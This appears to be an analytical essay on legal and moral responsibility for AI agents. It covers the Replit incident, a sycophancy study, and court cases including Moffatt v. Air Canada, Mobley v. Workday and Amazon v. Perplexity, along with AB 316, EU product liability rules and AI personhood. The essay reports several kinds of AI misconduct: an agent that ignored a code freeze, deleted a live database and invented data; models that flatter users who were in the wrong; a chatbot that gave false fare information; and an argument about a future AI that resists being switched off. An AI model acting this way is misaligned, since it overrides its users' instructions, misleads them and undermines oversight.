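Replit seems to deserve most of the blame. Nobody could have predicted the exact command, but the company could have predicted that an agent with access to a live database might damage it. Keeping test data apart from live data is an old precaution. Lemkin posted that the first rule his chief technology officer taught him was never to touch the live database. So Replit had enough knowledge and control to prevent this kind of accident, even by Matthias's conditions, and the case isn't a good example of a responsibility gap.

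Lemkin's share of the responsibility is smaller. He gave the agent access to real records after it had made unwanted changes and invented data. But he had told it to stop, and nothing on the platform enforced the instruction. He wrote, "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool," and asked how anyone could use it if it ignored orders. His complaint suggests that someone can call a system a tool and still hold its maker responsible.

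Lemkin didn't become a moral crumple zone, perhaps because Masad publicly accepted the fault within days. A user without an audience might have had more trouble getting a refund. If the database had belonged to one of Lemkin's customers, he would have owed that customer an explanation, since he chose to use the agent.

### When AI tells people they did nothing wrong

Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A reply that agrees with an accusation may come partly from sycophancy, the general tendency of language models to agree with users. Sycophancy usually benefits the user, and it can make her less willing to admit her own errors.

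In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models approved of the writer's behavior in 51 per cent of cases on average.

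The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their behavior. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where approval lowered willingness to make amends by 21 and 28 per cent.

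Approval in the reply affected these judgments, but a warmer, more human-like style made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a person. This gives reason to doubt that more mechanical wording will protect people's sense of responsibility, since a program that its makers call a supertool can also express approval.

The study compared approving replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply, so part of the difference may be because criticism made people more willing to apologize. All the participants lived in the United States. The disputes were between people, and none concerned damage that an AI system had done. The results therefore don't show that a flattering coding agent would have made Lemkin less willing to accept his share of the blame, though that possibility is worth testing.

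People also trusted the flattering replies more, rated them higher and said they were more likely to come back for advice. A company that trains its models on users' ratings may therefore have to accept lower ratings if it wants its users to admit their mistakes.

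## How does the law treat an AI system that acts?

A court can order someone to pay for harm without deciding who deserves the moral blame. Replit promised Lemkin a refund, but if it had refused, he would have had to show that the company was liable, meaning legally required to compensate him. Two areas of law offer models for cases like his: agency law, which covers people who act for others, and product law, which covers things people make and sell.

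### Agency law and product law

In agency law, a principal agrees that an agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent accepts. Suppose a collector authorizes a dealer to sell a painting for at least €5,000. If the dealer agrees on €5,500 with a buyer, the collector has to hand over the painting as though she had made the deal herself.

The collector may be bound by the sale even if the dealer disobeyed her. If her own conduct gave the buyer good reason to think the dealer could accept €4,000, the dealer had what lawyers call apparent authority, and she must honor the sale. But she can claim her loss from the dealer, because agents have to follow their principals' instructions.

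Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defect causes. US courts recognize three kinds of defect. A kettle can have a badly glued handle (a manufacturing defect), a shape that makes it tip over (a design defect), or no warning that its lid gets hot (a warning defect). Someone scalded because the handle came off doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the kettle's shape caused the accident, many courts require the injured person to show that a safer design was reasonably possible.

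An AI agent acts for its user, but it can't be an agent in the full legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. *Delegating to Machines*, a legal training slide deck, points out that AI systems aren't legal persons and can't be sued. A company is a legal person, so a travel company can be an agent even though its booking software can't.

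A legal agent consents to the job, owes the principal loyalty and pays damages for breaking the principal's instructions, but a program has no money of its own to pay them. The *Restatement* describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which is close to Shneiderman's view.

### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

US lawmakers addressed how software can buy things, even if it can't be an agent, before today's AI existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it.

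Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing. For example, if a supermarket's stock program orders 500 crates of apples from a wholesaler's program while the supermarket's manager is asleep, the supermarket still has to pay for them.

The act uses the term "electronic agent," but its drafters explain in their official comment that such an agent is a tool of the person who uses it, and that this person is generally responsible for the results. They also thought AI might one day let programs learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

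The act gives people some protection when they make a mistake in dealing with another party's program. If someone ordering from a company's electronic agent types 100 when she means 10, and the website gives her no chance to correct this, she can cancel the order as long as she reports the error promptly and hasn't benefited from the goods. But this rule doesn't clearly help someone whose own program made the mistake.

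### Who pays for a €900 ticket?

Suppose the passenger who went to bed had told his program to spend no more than €400, but it bought a nonrefundable €900 ticket to Vienna. Suppose also that US law applies. The table compares this purchase with the same one made by a human travel agent.

| | Who claims from whom | What they must prove | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human travel agent | The airline from the passenger, then the passenger from the agent | That the agent had authority, or appeared to; then that he ignored the limit | The passenger €400, the agent €500 |
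| AI agent as the passenger's tool | The airline from the passenger | That the order came from a program he was using | The passenger, €900 |
| AI agent as a defective product | The passenger from the developer | A defect, a type of loss that the law covers, and a link between them | The passenger, €900 |

The first row applies only if the human agent appeared to have authority, perhaps because the passenger had let him book expensive flights with the same airline before. Otherwise, the passenger would owe the airline nothing, and the airline could claim its loss from the agent.

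With the AI agent, the airline saw only an ordinary order and a valid card. Courts sometimes cancel a contract if one side made a mistake that the other side must have noticed. A court might do this for a €90,000 ticket, but €900 is a believable price for a last-minute flight.

A program that ignores a spending limit may well have a design defect, since a developer could easily block payments above the limit. But the product claim fails because US product liability mostly covers injuries and damage to other property, and the passenger has only lost money. If the program had also controlled his heating and let his pipes freeze and burst, he would have a much better claim.

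His best option is probably his contract with the developer. If the developer advertised that its program respects spending limits, he could argue that the developer broke a promise or misled him. But the terms of service may cap what the developer owes him, and few people would go to court over €500.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt did pursue a claim of about that size, against an airline whose chatbot had given false information. Rivers (2024) gives the facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, his ruling for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

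Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused a refund.

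The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the airline gave it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Accounts of the case often attribute that description of the chatbot to the airline itself. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

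The airline's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because agency law generally holds a company responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. Air Canada would have had to pay whether Rivers regarded the chatbot as an employee or as a web page, so he didn't have to decide how much of an agent it was.

Air Canada had to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The ruling's calculation contains two C$10 errors, both in the airline's favor, so Moffatt should probably have received C$20 more.

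The case is small but famous, and lawyers disagree about how much it adds. Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls it a milestone but also an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley considered it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis in his mailing-list message *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The ruling is good evidence that a company can't easily deny responsibility for its chatbot, but it therefore provides little guidance on software that takes actions nobody at the company planned.

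### Mobley v. Workday

Companies use Workday's software to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday, claiming its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

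Workday replied that it was only a software vendor and that the laws in question apply to employers and employment agencies. In January 2024, the court dismissed the original complaint. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Mobley then added the argument that Workday was the employers' agent.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an order from July of that year, accepted this argument as plausible. Judge Rita Lin reasoned roughly as follows:

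1. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. A third party can be an agent in this sense if an employer hands over one of its traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants.
3. According to the complaint, Workday's customers had handed over that function, because its software rejected some candidates and recommended others.
4. The laws don't distinguish between handing a function to a person and handing it to an automated system.
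5. Workday could therefore be liable as an agent.

The agent here is the company, not its software, but what the software does determines whether the company counts as an agent. Lin compared Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company isn't the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of an email provider whose service delivers the rejections.

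Lin's distinction is similar to Shneiderman's pair of terms, and it shows why a company might want to call its product a tool. The distinction may also be hard to apply. A program that ranks 500 applicants and leaves the choice to a manager formally only gives advice, but if the manager never looks past the first 20, the ranking has rejected the other 480.

Lin also worried that nobody would be liable for some harms, a legal problem similar to Matthias's responsibility gap. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, the victims would have nobody to sue for it.

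Lin's order did not find that Workday's software discriminates, because at this stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because Mobley had alleged no facts to show intent, and she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. The remaining claims concerned the software's unequal effects. In May 2025, she gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. That ruling could make the case very large, but it didn't decide whether Mobley was right.

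### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most direct ruling on whether an AI agent is a tool comes from a dispute about shopping with Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet has an optional AI feature called the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for moving around the site, and her own browser carries them out.

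Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block them. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. The court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized the access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered it irrelevant that the shoppers had given the Assistant access to their own accounts.

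Perplexity appealed. It compared the Assistant to the ordinary browser function that fills in a user's address, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers told the Assistant where to go, so Perplexity should answer for its actions. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization.
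2. "Whoever" means a person, which includes a company.
3. However advanced the Assistant may be, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."
4. The user's browser communicates with Amazon's computers, and Perplexity's servers do not.
5. So the user accesses Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and Perplexity doesn't access them.

People quote the third step, but the fourth matters more to the outcome. Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle who used it, so Amazon could have agreed that it was a tool and argued that Perplexity was using it. The court decided who used it based on which computer contacted Amazon.

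The result can therefore depend on where the program runs. If the Vienna passenger's program ran in a browser on his laptop, the visit to the airline's website would count as his under the same reasoning. If it ran on the developer's computers, a court might treat the visit as the developer's, even though the passenger had typed the same sentence and received the same ticket. Ropes & Gray notes that the court left open this possibility and the question of what happens as agents become more autonomous.

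The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges interpret an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. It feared that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people into criminals for using an AI browser. But it stressed that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not address whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, as Kieran McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

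Calling the Assistant a tool protects Perplexity but may leave its users exposed. In a footnote, the court observed that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that users could face serious legal claims if they don't check whether each website permits their software. He also sees Amazon's side, since the company had clearly stated that it didn't want these visits.

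Contract claims can be costly for companies as well. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA appeal against LinkedIn, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

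The night before, Amazon had blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a message saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated terms that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Amazon's complaints are about Meta, but its terms are an agreement with the shopper.

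No court has yet decided Amazon's case against Perplexity as a whole. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

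### California's ban on blaming the AI

Rivers rejected the idea that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law, AB 316, bars a similar defense. Since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI "autonomously" caused it.

Under the law, someone who sues still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was partly at fault. If a customer in Lemkin's position sued Replit in California, the company couldn't use the defense that its agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that the customer should never have connected the agent to live data.

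AB 316 may change less than it seems to, because a company that can't argue that the AI acted by itself can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The manufacturer of Matthias's elevator would make that argument. Courts will have to decide whether the harm must have been foreseeable in detail, down to the command that deleted Lemkin's database, or only in general. If general foreseeability is enough, the defense will rarely succeed.

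### The European Union's rules

The European Union has mostly chosen the product model. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that go on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

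An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears later if it still controlled the software, for example through updates.

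An ordinary customer could find it almost impossible to prove a defect inside a language model, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If proving the defect is still excessively difficult because of the case's technical complexity, and the customer shows that a defect is likely, the court can presume one. Manufacturers still have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defense. As in California, the outcome may depend largely on which defects count as discoverable.

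The Vienna passenger couldn't get his money back under the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not a bad purchase. It also excludes data that people use for professional purposes. If an AI agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, but the owner of a business database like Lemkin's would have to rely on contract or other national law. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The developers of a program like OpenClaw might therefore escape liability, but a company that sold a product built on it would not.

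The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims for harm involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Courts will continue to decide such claims under national law.

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI before it causes harm, defines an AI system as one that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The act explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement.

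"Varying levels" includes low ones, so both the program that ranks flights for the first passenger and the one that buys a ticket overnight could be AI systems. AB 316 uses a very similar definition. In both laws, autonomy helps determine which software the rules cover, but it doesn't move any duty from people to the software. The AI Act places its duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them. For high-risk systems, those duties include human oversight.

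### Should an AI system be a legal person?

All these rules place liability on a human being or a company. Some lawyers have suggested that the AI system itself could be liable, which would require making it a legal person. A legal person doesn't need to have a mind. A company, for example, is a legal person because the law lets it own property, sign contracts and appear in court.

The first practical argument for AI personhood is that it could make compensation easier to get. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. Suppose the program that bought the €900 ticket were a legal person with €10,000 of its own. The passenger could claim his €500 from it without showing that the developer had been careless or that the program was defective. The program could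 also be an agent in the full legal sense, with duties to him.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a more ambitious argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They worry that a highly capable future AI system with its own goals might have little reason to cooperate with people who can switch it off or take whatever it produces. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would benefit from cooperating and risk losing those benefits by breaking the rules. This argument depends on AI systems having stable goals, which is doubtful for today's products. But it better explains why the AI itself would need the rights than the argument about compensation does.

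*Of, for, and by the People* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, makes the best argument against personhood, which is that companies would use it to protect themselves. If the booking program caused €50,000 of damage, the victim might get only the €10,000 in the program's account, while the developer kept its profits. Companies already limit their owners' liability in a similar way, but a company has directors whom a court can question, fine or imprison. Taking a program's money is unlikely to make its developer more careful if the developer can launch another program.

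Someone would also have to provide the program's €10,000. Presumably the developer would, and would raise its prices, roughly as it would if the law made it buy insurance. Compulsory insurance would compensate the same passenger without creating a new kind of legal person. So the need for compensation doesn't seem to me to justify making AI systems legal persons, at least while every system has an identifiable developer or operator.

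 Some legislatures have already decided against personhood. Idaho ruled it out for AI in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024.

The case for legal personhood would be stronger if an AI system kept running after its developer had closed and its user had disappeared, because a victim would then have nobody else to sue. Even so, a court would have to decide whether the legal person was the model, one running copy of it, or the account that holds the money. Before the trial, someone could copy or alter the model or the running copy, or empty the account.
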